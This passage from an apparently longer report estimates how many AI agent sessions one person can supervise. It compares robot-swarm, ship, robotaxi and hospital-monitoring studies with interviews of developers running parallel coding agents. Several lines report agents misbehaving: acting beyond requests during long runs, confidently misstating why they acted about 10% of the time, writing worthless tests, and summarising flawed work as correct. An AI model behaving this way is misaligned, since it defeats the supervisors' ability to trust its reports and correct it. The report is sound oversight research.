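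Measuring each supervisor makes more sense if the measurement is good enough, which takes more than one test. Heil's test took two hours, yet its questions were only moderately consistent with one another (a reliability of 0.59, where 1 is perfect), and its scores correlated only weakly with ratings from colleagues and supervisors. Planting faults in real work is also imprecise when there are few faults. If a supervisor truly catches 70% of faults, a test with 20 planted faults usually gives a result within about 20 percentage points of that, which is too rough to tell a good supervisor from a mediocre one. With 100 faults, the margin shrinks to about 9 points, but planting that many at two a week takes almost a year.

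Until those results exist, the safest policy is to start everyone on the same low number of sessions and add more only while they keep finding the planted faults. Repeating the test would also detect a decline at any age, including one caused by fatigue or a move to unfamiliar code.

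## Simulator and field trials with several robots or vehicles

Robotics researchers have often given people different numbers of machines to look after and recorded where performance falls. In earlier simulations that Cummings and Mitchell cite, one operator could control from 1 to 12 unmanned aircraft, or from 1 to 8 ground vehicles. In later trials, one person supervised about 100 machines. The results seem to vary mainly because of how much the person had to do and decide for each machine.

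### Four, eight and twelve search robots

In *How Search and its Subtasks Scale in N Robots* (Lee, Velagapudi and colleagues, 2009), people used teams of 4, 8 and 12 robots to search a simulated disaster site for victims. *Effects of Automation on Situation Awareness in Controlling Robot Teams* (Lewis and Sycara, 2011) describes the setup. The site was a maze-like hall full of rooms and furniture, and operators steered each robot by marking points on a map. When they saw a victim in a robot's video, they had to work out where the robot was and which way it was facing, then mark the victim's position on the map.

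The 45 participants worked in three groups of 15. One group both steered the robots and searched for victims. Another only steered, trying to cover as much ground as possible. The third only searched. Its robots followed typical routes from the steering group, while participants controlled the cameras and paused a robot when they needed to mark a victim. Comparing the groups could show whether steering or searching was the bottleneck.

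People who both steered the robots and searched their video for victims performed better with eight robots than with four, but worse with 12 than with eight. Their workload rose with each increase, and they achieved less per robot. *Choosing autonomy modes for multirobot search* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2010) reports that people doing both jobs could not manage 12 robots and found only half as many victims as those who only searched. Yet they explored about as much ground as people who only steered. They apparently kept the robots moving but paid too little attention to the video, a problem that measuring only the ground covered would have missed.

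Wang, Hsu and colleagues concluded that navigation was the bottleneck and the best task to automate. But automating it would not remove the limit completely. People who only searched marked victims' locations more accurately than those doing the whole job, but their accuracy still fell as the number of robots rose.

In a follow-up that Lewis and Sycara describe, 60 pairs of people each ran 24 robots. Pairs whose robots planned their own routes found more victims and marked them more accurately than pairs who steered by hand, although they covered no more ground. However, timing data suggested that they were slightly less aware of each robot's position and heading. *Process and performance in human-robot teams* (Lewis, Lee and Chien, 2011) likewise concludes that automatic route planning improved performance but may have weakened situation awareness.

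The pairs experiments also tested whether supervisors should pool their robots. *Human Teams for Large Scale Multirobot Control* (Lee, Chien and colleagues, 2009) compared pairs in which each person had 12 robots with pairs who shared all 24. When people steered the robots by hand, those with their own robots searched a slightly larger area, but neither group found more victims than the other. Two supervisors who share a pool of agent sessions may gain just as little, since each has to get to know twice as many sessions.

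Success in these tasks also depended on how accurately people had to mark a victim's location. In an experiment with four robots, people found an average of 4.5 victims when a mark within 2 metres counted, but 2.7 when it had to be within 75 centimetres. Similarly, a supervisor might notice that something is wrong in an agent's code much more often than they can find the faulty line.

That experiment compared live video with saved panoramas, which people could search when they had time. The two roughly correspond to watching work live and reviewing it once finished. People with live video found more victims under the looser standards, perhaps because they could drive closer. Among them, those who switched between robots more often did better, but switching made no such difference with panoramas. Lewis and Sycara therefore expected saved images to help more with larger teams, when live video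 might demand more attention than one person has.

### What one person commanded in the 100-robot trials

The best-known claim for a much higher number comes from OFFSET, a programme of the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) concludes that one person can. In November 2021, two commanders took turns running a mixed swarm of small drones and ground robots in a mock town at a US Army base. On the main trial days, 81 to 93 real vehicles were available, and the team added between 30 and 125 simulated ones. The robots looked for printed tags that represented explosives, hostile fighters and useful information, among other things.

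The commander wore a virtual-reality headset showing a model of the town and mostly gave orders to groups, such as to survey a building. Software chose suitable vehicles nearby, each vehicle planned its own route, and drones with low batteries flew home by themselves. The team also prepared mission plans beforehand, so the commander could launch many vehicles with one signal. On one day, the opening plan contained eight such orders for a swarm of 91 vehicles. In a news release from Oregon State University, Adams compared the commander to a quarterback who selects a play and makes small adjustments to it.

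If we count only the sessions that report directly to a person, as proposed earlier, that opening looks more like eight sessions with many sub-agents than like 91 sessions. The comparison isn't exact, since any single vehicle could get stuck and need the commander's help. But the commander's position resembles that of a developer who has one lead agent distribute a routine change to 90 sub-agents, rather than that of a developer with 90 unrelated tasks.

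Commanders could also pick vehicles one by one, and both said that this increased their workload. One felt "red lined" when doing it continuously. This commander once had to launch only the simulated drones from a mixed group, knowing that choosing a real one by mistake could endanger the crew on the ground. While selecting individual vehicles, the commanders could not attend to higher-level tasks. The same person could therefore command dozens of vehicles or struggle with far fewer, depending on whether the software could be trusted to choose them.

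### What overloaded the commanders

Adams, Hamell and Walker estimated workload every five seconds from measurements such as heart rate, breathing, posture and speech. They scored it from 0 to 100 and counted 60 or more as overload. The score does not measure utilisation, so a 60 does not mean that the commander was busy 60% of the time. Of the 12,181 usable estimates, 377 (about 3%) were in the overload range. These add up to roughly half an hour in 17 hours of data, spread over 8 of the 12 recorded shifts.

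The overload depended on more than the number of vehicles. The longest spell of overload in any shift lasted 4 minutes and 15 seconds, when the radio network kept failing and the team was switching to 30 simulated vehicles. About half an hour later, the same commander had more than 100 simulated vehicles at work, and the workload estimates mostly stayed in the normal range.

On the day DARPA's guests came to watch, the commander tried to keep as many vehicles moving as possible. During the first 35 minutes, 16% of the workload estimates were in the overload range, compared with 5% afterwards. The highest estimates came while the commander, having lost situation awareness, was trying to regain it for many vehicles at once. The commander had to work out which vehicles were still blocked near the launch area, and whether those coming back had finished their tasks or been knocked out.

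Brown (2023) explains in *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* that the programme aimed to launch 250 vehicles from a limited space, where they would predictably get in each other's way. These vehicles tended to get stuck at the same time, which violates the assumption in the queueing model described earlier that sessions stop independently.

Agents that depend on the same test server or code library could also stop at the same time. If five sessions stop at once and each needs 3 minutes of attention, they wait an average of 6 minutes, and the last waits 12. With ten sessions, the last waits 27 minutes. A supervisor who realises that the sessions stopped for the same reason might fix the problem once for all of them.

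For the largest shift, with 190 real and simulated vehicles available, the two commanders split the town between them. One found the work easier, but the other found it harder, partly because of the extra talking and partly because it was sometimes unclear whose orders had caused something near the boundary. Two developers whose agents edit neighbouring parts of a program could have the same difficulty.

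These trials are weak evidence about how many machines an ordinary supervisor could oversee reliably. Both commanders had helped develop the system and had been on the project since 2017. Other people watched for safety, changed batteries and told the commander which orders to give, so the commander was far from supervising alone. The workload estimates are also uncertain. No eye tracker fitted inside the headset, so the researchers estimated visual workload from a model of someone supervising a single aircraft. Stress probably inflated some of the other measurements.

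The trials show that a well-supported expert can keep directing about 100 robots and complete missions with them. They don't give a detection rate, because the researchers measured workload, stress and fatigue, not how many problems the commanders missed. Adams told The Corvallis Advocate that the work was a first step and not "a final solution that shows everything is OK".

### More drones without more decisions

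Adams, Sanchez and colleagues (2024), in *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation*, found no significant increase in workload when pilots supervised 80 to 100 delivery drones in flight instead of 25 to 30. Each pilot spent an hour at each level, using the simulator of Wing, a drone delivery company that took part in the study. In both sessions, a crewed aircraft came close, then two more did, and later the weather turned bad. Pilots' situation awareness was good to very good throughout. The researchers concluded that their results "debunk" the theory that more drones make pilots perform worse.

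The evidence is too weak to support that claim. Only six pilots did the session with 80 to 100 drones, so the study could easily have missed a real difference. They also did it second, after practising with fewer drones, which could have hidden some of the extra difficulty.

Even if the result is right, tripling the number of drones did not triple the pilot's decisions. The drones handled most problems themselves, and the number of crewed aircraft and weather changes to watch for stayed the same. The pilot's main choice was whether to pause the whole operation. The awareness questions covered erratic aircraft nearby and the state of the whole system, but not what any particular delivery drone was doing.

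A person could similarly supervise 100 agents running the same data transfer if the main job were to stop them all when the database failed. If each agent were writing a different feature, the supervisor would have to understand 100 sets of requirements.

*Multi-Agent Autonomy* (2021) describes a team whose robots explored underground in a competition that allowed each team one human supervisor once the robots had gone in. The team at first planned for very little human involvement, but in the field the supervisor found that robots sometimes reported the wrong kind of object or the wrong location. The number of judgements grew with the fleet, and the supervisor's workload rose substantially until the team improved the software for overseeing the robots.

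This is closer to checking agents' work than delivery flights are. A robot that confidently reports the wrong object doesn't stop or signal for help, so somebody has to compare its report with the evidence. More robots produce more reports to check.

### Ships, cars and the time left to act

Someone who supervises several vehicles remotely may have only seconds to prevent an accident. Veitch, Alsos and Cheng (2024), in *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*, varied the time available to intervene in a ship simulator. Participants, who were either experienced navigators or gamers, supervised one or three ships. They watched passively for 5 or 30 minutes and then had 20 or 60 seconds to intervene.

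Veitch and colleagues found that people performed worse when they had three ships instead of one, when they had little time, and when they had no software to support their decisions. Longer monitoring affected boredom but made only a minor difference to performance. Neither navigators nor gamers did better overall.

Suppose an operator needs 15 seconds to understand what is happening on a ship and another 10 to respond. With a 60-second limit, the operator can handle two simultaneous emergencies but not three. With a 20-second limit, the operator is too slow even for one, so reducing the number of ships would not help, and the only solutions would be earlier warnings, faster understanding or a ship that can protect itself.

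Real operators may need much longer. *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025) cites a survey on conventional merchant ships suggesting that regaining situation awareness and responding can take minutes, including the time to walk to the controls. According to the paper, there is no known published demonstration that one operator can robustly supervise several ships in realistic conditions. The paper proposes that a ship in trouble should gain time by making a cautious manoeuvre by itself, which the operator can override at any moment.

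Some plans for autonomous shipping are much more ambitious. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025) describes a "six-ships concept" in which one operator inspects each of six ships for about 10 minutes every hour, in open sea with little traffic. The fan-out formula gives the same number, since each ship runs alone for 50 minutes and then needs 10 minutes of attention:

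- fan-out = 50 ÷ 10 + 1 = 6

This schedule fills the hour and leaves no time for emergencies. Operators in earlier studies did markedly worse above 70% utilisation. To stay below that level, one person could take only four ships, which would keep them busy 67% of the time. With six ships, even on a perfect schedule, the operator would take 25 minutes on average to return to a ship that developed a problem between inspections without setting off an alarm. According to the review, current interfaces make it hard to monitor even one uncrewed ship effectively.

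Results from road vehicles are somewhat more encouraging. *Introducing ROADS* (2025) compared ways for remote operators to guide automated vehicles past road works. Its data suggest that people can handle several requests at once, within limits, and the operators were more satisfied with two requests than with one. One request may have been too little work, as the underload theory of vigilance would predict. But these operators were alert and rested, and their satisfaction doesn't show how well they would notice a dangerous situation.

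The method of control also affects how many vehicles one person can help. An operator with a steering wheel can drive only one car at a time, but an operator who tells a car where to go can help another while the first follows its instructions. Agents already work in the second way, since they write the code themselves.

### What carries over to AI agents

In these trials, people could run more machines when routine control was automated, until searching, judging or handling several faults at once became the limit. AI agents start with most of the routine control automated, so a supervisor who has to judge the work of separate agents is in much the same position as the people who only searched the robots' video. Those people coped better than people who also had to steer, but they were still less accurate with twelve robots than with four.

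Those robot numbers should not be converted directly into session numbers, because some robot errors are visible from position alone. A map can show at a glance that a robot has stopped in a doorway or is flying the wrong way. An agent's position in a list of steps only shows its progress, so it may show that the agent is 80% finished without revealing that it misunderstood the task.

The robots' failures were also easier to name than those of AI agents, which can misread a requirement in more ways than anyone can list. OFFSET vehicles could be blocked, out of contact, low on battery or knocked out, and the software displayed most of these conditions. The tags they searched for were easy for cameras to read, and Adams, Hamell and Walker acknowledge that a system with less reliable recognition could increase the commander's workload.

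Richard and colleagues point out that an agent that keeps a memory may behave differently from one week to the next, even if nobody has deliberately altered it. A supervisor who has learned to trust such an agent might therefore be relying on outdated knowledge of it within a week. Richard and colleagues also warn that delegation between agents speeds up activity and leaves less time between a failure and its consequences.

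The trials were also short. Wing's pilots worked for an hour at a time and OFFSET commanders for at most three and a half hours, whereas a developer may supervise agents all day. Wing's researchers scheduled unusual events in half of each hour, which gave pilots regular reasons to pay attention, but a developer may see a serious fault only once a week. People often miss rare targets, so these trials probably overstate how reliably someone would detect such a fault.

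A drone in the OFFSET trials had 10 to 20 minutes of battery life, and a ship keeps moving while its operator thinks. Most coding agents, by contrast, can stop safely and wait, provided they have not already done something irreversible. Supervisors who have agents pause before risky actions therefore face less time pressure than ship operators do, but they still have to recognise a bad request.

Robots searching separate rooms also interfere with one another less than agents changing the same program. Lewis and Sycara explain that each extra independent robot adds only its own demand on the operator, while robots that must cooperate also require the operator to plan and coordinate their actions. Richard and colleagues note that agents' outputs can each be valid and still conflict when combined.

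If any two sessions could conflict, the number of pairs to consider grows much faster than the number of sessions:

- possible pairs = sessions × (sessions − 1) ÷ 2

A supervisor who checks each of 12 changes separately, however carefully, has not checked whether they work together. Four sessions make 6 pairs that could conflict, eight make 28 and twelve make 66. Few of these pairs will conflict, and automated tests can catch some of those that do.

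## Jobs in which one person already watches many cases

The robot trials were short, but some people watch many cases for a living. They include hospital technicians who monitor heart rhythms, anaesthesiologists who cover several operations at once, and staff who help driverless taxis. Researchers have measured what happens in the two medical jobs when one person takes on more patients. The leading driverless taxi company publishes how many cars its staff cover, but no company discloses how often the cars need help.

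### Watching up to 48 heart rhythms

In cardiac telemetry, electrodes on a patient's chest send the heart's rhythm to a screen, often in another part of the hospital. A technician watches many patients' rhythms and calls a nurse when one looks dangerous. The most urgent rhythm is ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart quivers instead of pumping and the patient can die within minutes.

In *Patient load effects on response time to critical arrhythmias in cardiac telemetry* (2015), Segall and colleagues assigned 42 telemetry technicians and cardiac nurses to watch 16, 24, 32, 40 or 48 patients for four hours. The traces came from real patients, except for one simulated patient who went into ventricular fibrillation during the session. Participants also documented events and made phone calls, as they would at work.

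People with more patients took longer to report the fibrillation and did worse on their other tasks. The share who missed a 20-second goal was significantly higher with 48 patients than with any other number. The trial does not establish that 40 patients are safe, although AHRQ PSNet, a US government site on patient safety, cites a study that found significant delays above 40. The trial split 42 people among five loads, so each group had only about eight people, and one person changes a group's failure rate by roughly 12 percentage points. It could easily have missed a real difference between 24 patients and 40.

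The Cleveland Clinic, an American hospital group, has used the highest of these loads. According to Cardiovascular Business, each technician in its central monitoring unit watched up to 48 patients, with lead technicians on site to help interpret rhythms. Cleveland Clinic's *Centralized Cardiac Telemetry Monitoring Slashes Alarm Fatigue, Saves Lives* covers the unit's first 13 months, when it monitored 99,048 patients. Emergency teams went to 3,243 of them, and 979 of those had shown a change in heart rate or rhythm within the previous hour. The unit detected the problem and correctly notified staff in 772 of these 979 cases (79%).

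The 79% is a detection rate from real emergencies, and such data are rare for any supervisory job. The other 207 cases were misses, although in some the technician may have seen the problem but not passed on a warning. The 79% combines technicians watching different numbers of patients, so it can't show how many of the 207 a less busy technician would have caught. The rate later rose to 84%.

The unit sent nurses 410,534 notifications in those 13 months, about 530 for each emergency it detected. Many reported lesser problems that a nurse would want to know about. But Cleveland Clinic says less than 10% of telemetry alerts matter immediately, and staff who hear too many irrelevant ones stop reacting. The clinic therefore required doctors to give a standard medical reason for putting a patient on telemetry. This cut the number of low-risk patients monitored each week by 15.5%, and cardiac arrests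 did not increase (122, compared with 126 in the preceding 13 months). Supervisors of agents could similarly stop watching sessions whose mistakes would be easy to fix, and review those sessions at the end.

Detecting a problem helps only if somebody is free to act on it. For *Effect of Remote Cardiac Monitoring System Design on Response Time*, Segall, Joines and colleagues (2022) staged simulated emergencies in six units of three working hospitals. Responses were slower when nurses felt busier and when the monitoring station was away from the unit. Responses were faster in hospitals where an intermediary passed on the warning than in those where the monitoring technician contacted the nurse directly. The hospitals differed in other ways, so the intermediary may not have been the cause. But an intermediary might know which nurse is free, while a technician may have to keep calling one who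 is busy with another patient.

Heart traces are also much easier to check than agents' records. A trained technician can recognise ventricular fibrillation from only a few seconds of trace, and it looks much the same in every patient.

### Covering several operations

An anaesthesiologist who covers several operations has to understand each patient in more depth. Burns and colleagues studied patient outcomes under this arrangement in *Association of Anesthesiologist Staffing Ratio With Surgical Patient Morbidity and Mortality* (2022), using records of 578,815 adults who had major surgery other than heart surgery at 23 US hospitals between 2010 and 2017. For each patient, they calculated the average number of operations the anaesthesiologist was covering during the surgery. A patient whose anaesthesiologist covered two operations for the first two hours and four for the last hour would have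 an average of 2.7.

The researchers then matched patients on their health, the type of operation and the hospital, and compared how many died within 30 days or had one of six kinds of major complication:

| Operations covered, on average | Patients | Death or major complication | Extra cases per 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 1, up to 2 | 247,057 | 5.06% | (baseline) |
| More than 2, up to 3 | 216,193 | 5.25% | 1.9 |
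| More than 3, up to 4 | 67,010 | 5.75% | 6.9 |

The remaining 48,555 patients had an anaesthesiologist who covered only their operation. The increase for two to three operations is small and barely distinguishable from chance. The increase for three to four is much clearer, with the odds of a bad outcome 15% higher than at baseline (95% confidence interval 9% to 21%). If the heavier coverage caused the whole difference, it harmed about 460 of the 67,010 patients in that group.

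These ratios were not assigned at random, and matching can adjust only for what hospitals record. Anaesthesiologists may cover four operations mainly on busy days, when surgeons and ward nurses are also overstretched, which could account for some of the extra complications. A bias in the other direction is just as plausible. Sachin Kheterpal, an anaesthesiologist quoted in the University of Michigan's *Surgery risks go up depending upon the anesthesiologist’s workload*, said that covering four rooms should be "reserved for situations where we think it's safe". If hospitals do this, patients in the last group had easier operations in ways the records may not show, and the true effect of heavier coverage is larger than it appears in the table.

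A nurse anaesthetist or another qualified clinician stays with each patient throughout the operation, under the anaesthesiologist's direction. The equivalent for agents would be one supervisor overseeing four sessions, each with its own trained person watching it live. Even with that help, outcomes got worse when an anaesthesiologist covered three to four operations, so this study does not support the idea that one person alone can safely oversee four demanding sessions.

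The effect is also too small for a single hospital to notice. A department that does 1,000 such operations a year would expect about 51 bad outcomes at the lower rate and 58 at the higher one, but the count typically varies by about seven from year to year by chance alone. A software company that doubled the number of agent sessions per supervisor might likewise see nothing unusual in its records, even if more faults were getting through.

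### When everyone needs help at eight in the morning

Epstein and Dexter (2012), in *Influence of Supervision Ratios by Anesthesiologists on First-case Starts and Critical Portions*, used a year of records for 24 operating rooms at a Philadelphia hospital to calculate how often, at different supervision ratios, there would have been too few anaesthesiologists for the patients who needed one at the same time. They marked the minutes in which an anaesthesiologist should be present, such as when a patient goes under or wakes up, when staff turn the patient over, or when blood oxygen stays below 90% for two minutes.

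With one anaesthesiologist for every two rooms, there would have been at least one such lapse on 35% of days, even though anaesthesiologists in this calculation could cover for one another. On a day with all 24 rooms in use, a lapse meant that at least 13 rooms needed an anaesthesiologist at once for five minutes or more.

The lapses happened because hospitals like to start the day's first operations together, so many patients go under anaesthesia at the same time. They peaked before 8 a.m., and medical emergencies accounted for only about 15% of the critical minutes. If two rooms each need the anaesthesiologist for a fifth of the day at unrelated times, those periods overlap 4% of the time, but they are certain to overlap if both rooms start at 7:15.

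A developer who starts six agents at nine o'clock on tasks of similar length creates the same rush, first when the agents ask early questions and again when they finish. Starting one every ten minutes would spread out the calls without reducing their number. Epstein and Dexter likewise recommend staggering the first operations or having more anaesthesiologists at the start of the day. They also describe an earlier French simulation in which adding one unassigned "floater" anaesthesiologist greatly reduced the risk of a lapse.

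Often a lapse only delays the start of a patient's anaesthesia, by about 22 minutes on average if the anaesthesiologist is starting another case. A lapse is dangerous when the second patient has a problem that can't wait. Adding rooms makes both kinds of lapse more common.

### One assistant for 43 robotaxis

Robotaxi companies have much higher ratios. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that, as of 17 February 2026, the company had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles per assistant. The 70 include a US team that handles collisions and deals with the police, so fewer are free for ordinary requests, but some of the 3,000 vehicles are presumably charging or parked.

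Waymo states that these assistants respond when a car's software asks for information and don't continuously monitor any vehicle. The software steers and brakes throughout, and it can reject their advice. The ratio of 43 cars per assistant therefore depends on how often cars request help, not on how many cars one person can follow. Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) adds that Waymo has never had its staff drive a robotaxi remotely on US roads. Tesla does let its assistants drive remotely, at up to 10 miles an hour.

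Nobody outside the companies can work out how busy these people are. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026) reports that the senator asked seven companies how often their cars need help, and all seven refused to answer. Waymo's own figures set some limits. Seventy people on duty around the clock work a total of 11,760 hours a week, and the cars give about 400,000 rides, or 34 for each hour an assistant works. An assistant who is busy 70% of the time can handle 42 one-minute requests an hour, which is more than one per ride. If each request takes five minutes, the assistant can handle only eight an hour, or about one for every four rides. The ratio of 43 to one could therefore work whether the cars rarely need help or need it on most trips.

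The refusal matters to anyone using robotaxis as a model for supervising agents, because the assistants' workload at a ratio of 43 depends on how often cars call for help. Waymo would have plenty of people to spare if each car called once a week, but its assistants would be close to their limit if each car called once an hour.

Assistants can also give wrong answers. Markey's office describes a federal investigation that found a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from an assistant. The companies had all told Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. One incident doesn't establish an error rate, but it shows that a timely request for help can still lead to a dangerous mistake.

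### Why the ratios differ so much

An anaesthesiologist covers up to four cases and a robotaxi assistant about 43 cars. The difference depends partly on what happens if nobody answers, and has little to do with how much attention people have. A robotaxi that can't reach an assistant is often designed to pull over, so a slow answer usually just causes a delay, though Markey's office objects that a car may need advice to reach the roadside safely. A patient whose airway closes can't wait, so each operating room has its own clinician.

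Most coding agents can stop and wait, like the car. But a car asks for help when it detects a problem, and the agents that cause most concern here are the ones that don't detect theirs. In telemetry, a technician watches the traces and the equipment raises alarms by itself, so patients don't have to call for help. The alarms can catch an unconscious patient, but many of them are false.

How many cases one person can watch also depends on what that person must do after noticing a problem. The technician only has to phone a nurse, who examines the patient and decides what to do. A technician who also had to go to the bedside and treat the patient could not watch 48 patients. A developer who notices something odd in a session usually has to investigate it, decide what went wrong and correct it while the other sessions wait.

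Staff size can matter more than any of this. When 70 assistants share one queue, whoever is free takes the next request. If each assistant is busy 70% of the time and requests arrive at random, standard queueing theory implies that fewer than one request in a hundred has to wait. With a single assistant who is just as busy, about 70 in a hundred have to wait. In the French simulation that Epstein and Dexter describe, there were also fewer lapses in hospitals with more operating rooms, where more anaesthesiologists could cover for one another.

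Sharing works well when someone unfamiliar with the case can answer the question. An assistant can look through a car's cameras and judge whether a lane is closed without knowing anything about the trip. A colleague who takes over a question about someone else's coding session first has to learn what the session is for. Sharing did not help the pairs who ran 24 simulated robots. A team of developers would probably gain most from sharing simple permission requests and least from sharing design questions.

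Sharing also stops helping when many requests arrive at once. The Philadelphia hospital's anaesthesiologists could already cover for one another, but the morning rush still overwhelmed them. If a power cut switched off a city's traffic lights, hundreds of robotaxis could stop in the same minute, too many for 70 assistants to answer promptly.

An organisation's everyday use of a ratio shows only that it can sustain that ratio, not that its oversight is reliable. Cleveland Clinic's technicians each watched up to 48 patients, the load at which people in the telemetry trial most often missed the 20-second goal. Anaesthesiologists covered up to four operations at once for years before anyone compared outcomes on this scale. A higher ratio saves money immediately, but the extra harm is hard to notice because it is spread over thousands of cases and looks like bad luck in each one.

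### Rules that set a number and rules that don't

Regulators have sometimes set a fixed limit, as in the US Federal Aviation Administration's rules for small drones, which allow a pilot to fly only one at a time without a waiver. The limit is the same whether the pilot steers the drone by hand or the drone plans its own route, so it doesn't account for most of what determines workload. It is also far below the 80 to 100 delivery drones in the simulated fleets described earlier. But the waiver process sensibly requires anyone who wants to fly more drones to show that they can do it safely.

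Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older people, pays for an anaesthesiologist to direct at most four operations at once. Epstein and Dexter explain that the anaesthesiologist must also personally take part in the most demanding stages, including putting the patient to sleep and waking them. Many hospitals don't tell their anaesthesiologists how a patient is insured, so the anaesthesiologists follow the rule for every patient.

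The duty to be present restricts supervisors much more than the limit on the number of rooms. Four rooms are allowed, but the Philadelphia records show that even two would have been too many on about a third of days unless the hospital delayed some operations. A rule for agents could similarly require the supervisor to read certain actions, such as payments or deletions, in full before approving them. The number of sessions one person could oversee would then fall automatically for agents that take many such actions.

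The limit also depends on who is doing the work. American accreditation rules let an anaesthesiologist supervise at most two trainee doctors at once, although the same anaesthesiologist may direct more nurse anaesthetists. By the same logic, a supervisor should oversee fewer sessions when a new model arrives, until there is some record of how it fails.

There are no federal standards for remote assistance of robotaxis, according to Senator Markey's office. The senator plans legislation that will cover where assistants work, how quickly signals reach them, what qualifications they need and what companies must report (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). The list does not include a maximum number of cars per assistant. Compulsory reporting might be more useful than such a limit, since a regulator who knew how often cars call and how long each call takes could calculate how busy the assistants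 are.

The European Union's AI Act doesn't set a general ratio either. Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or to run critical infrastructure, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, avoid relying on it too much, and override or stop it. The oversight must match the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. Most coding agents fall outside the high-risk category.

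This wording can adapt to new technology, while a fixed number may soon be too strict or too loose. The wording is also much harder to enforce than a number. An inspector can count drones, but to show that someone can't effectively oversee 30 sessions, the inspector would need a measured detection rate or something close to it. A company could give that person a stop button and a training course and claim to have complied.

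Article 14 specifies a number of supervisors only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. At least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

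## What studies of people supervising AI agents have found

Many software developers now routinely run several agents at once, so researchers can study how many sessions they open and what goes wrong. Most of the evidence comes from interviews and from Anthropic's records of its own staff and customers, so we know much more about what supervisors do than about how many faults they catch.

### Three sessions at once

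Eight of the 14 developers whom Long and colleagues interviewed at Microsoft Research usually ran three coding sessions at once, and most ran between two and four. The most each developer had ever run at once ranged from three to eight, except for one who described handing small, isolated issues to 20 sessions in the cloud.

Long and colleagues advertised for people with extensive experience of running more than two sessions in parallel, so hardly anyone who normally runs one would have replied. Half the participants were doctoral students on internships. Even these experienced users did 49% of their coding with a single session and 45% with several. Three sessions is therefore what experienced users choose when they work in parallel, and the average for all developers is probably lower.

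They usually opened another session because they had nothing to do while the first one worked. Additional sessions soon use up that spare time. A developer who ran five or six sessions described "pretty much always answering questions from the machine". In the queueing example, five or six sessions keep the supervisor busy 80% to 88% of the time, which roughly fits that description.

Ten of the 14 developers arranged their windows to see every session at a glance, but they still missed updates when they turned away, even briefly. Five of the ten split their main screen into two to four panes, which made each pane so small that they easily overlooked details. To tell whether a session was still working, developers looked for a moving icon, such as the dot that blinks while the coding assistant Copilot is busy. When the icon stops, the agent may have finished, failed or asked a question. Developers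 sometimes found an agent waiting on an unanswered question.

Others watched for tasks that ran too long, such as a deployment that should have taken two or three minutes and was still running after ten. This works only if the supervisor knows how long a task should take, which is harder to judge for six unfamiliar tasks than for one routine task.

Seven developers kept written logs of what each session had decided and produced. One found the agents' own logs overwhelming and asked for summaries instead. Another read so many of these files that they said, "I'm not looking at code." These notes make it quicker to return to a session, but if an agent has misread a requirement, its summary will probably present the work as correct.

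Some also found the work tiring. One said that after a while, keeping track of different features would leave your brain "fried quickly". These remarks don't show how many sessions it takes to exhaust someone, or whether tired developers miss more.

People who run many more sessions tend to describe either tasks that need little from them or a new bottleneck. The engineer Duthu ran up to a dozen coding agents and struggled to review all the code. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* quotes an engineer named Kai, who opens three or four sessions, lets software approve their actions and checks in when necessary. But when Claude reviews a colleague's code for Kai, Kai turns off automatic approval and reads each review, which presumably lowers the number of sessions Kai can oversee.

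Such accounts are biased toward success, because people who tried a dozen sessions and gave up are less likely to write about it, and companies are less likely to publish their stories.

### Checking afterwards instead of watching

The 17 developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed in July and August 2025 hardly ever watched an agent work. Most never looked at its reasoning on their own initiative, and the others only glanced at it. Dhanorkar and colleagues think this was partly because the developers split large jobs into small pieces that they could test separately, so an agent usually finished before there was much to watch.

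Agents now run for much longer. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes newer models as suited to working for hours on large tasks. A supervisor who only glances at such a run sees almost none of it. In 2025, one developer noticed that after 30 minutes to an hour, an agent would start doing things nobody had asked for.

Developers looked for rough cues, such as an unusually long run or a conversation with too many turns, instead of watching the agents. These cues could reveal an agent stuck in a loop, but not the session writing worthless tests, which might well finish on time.

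The developers talked most about reviewing finished work, which was hard partly because they had not written the code. One wanted to change something as small as a font size and first spent quite a while working out the code. Another compared reviewing an agent's code to reading someone else's handwriting.

Every correction also restarts the review. An agent that fixes one thing may alter others, so developers felt they had to read the whole change again. In the queueing example, suppose each 12-minute run leads to one round of fixes, which takes the agent 3 minutes and needs another full 3-minute review. The session then runs for 15 minutes in total and takes up 6 minutes of the supervisor's time:

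- fan-out = 15 ÷ 6 + 1 = 3.5, instead of 5

To save time, some developers judged an agent's work by its plan and assumed the agent had followed it. But agents don't always describe their own work accurately. One developer estimated that an agent gave the wrong reason for its actions 10% of the time, and sounded just as confident as usual when it did.

Others treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. This is riskier with several sessions open, because the developer can end up using one session's work to check another's. In the earlier example of three sessions, the developer might accept a faulty bug fix because it passes the worthless tests that another session wrote.

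Twelve of the 17 developers worked for the same company as the researchers, and all of them used agents at least weekly. Dhanorkar and colleagues expect less experienced people to find oversight harder. They say the participants aimed for efficient oversight and accepted that it would be imperfect. That choice is worrying for a payment system, though reasonable for a prototype.

### Six agent hours for every working hour

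Anthropic's figures for its own workforce look much higher. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August 2026, the agents employees directed worked six hours for every hour the employees worked. The ratio was 19 to 1 in the research departments, according to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the study.

According to the Korean summary, Anthropic counted only interactive sessions that employees had started themselves, but added the hours of any sub-agents and left out waits of more than 30 minutes. It calculated human hours by multiplying the number of employees by 40 hours a week. The figure therefore does not mean that one person supervised six sessions.

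Six to one therefore means 240 agent hours a week for each employee. The number of sessions running at once depends on when those hours fall and how many of them belong to sub-agents:

| When the agents work | Hours from sub-agents | Sessions running at once, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Only during a 40-hour week | None | 6 |
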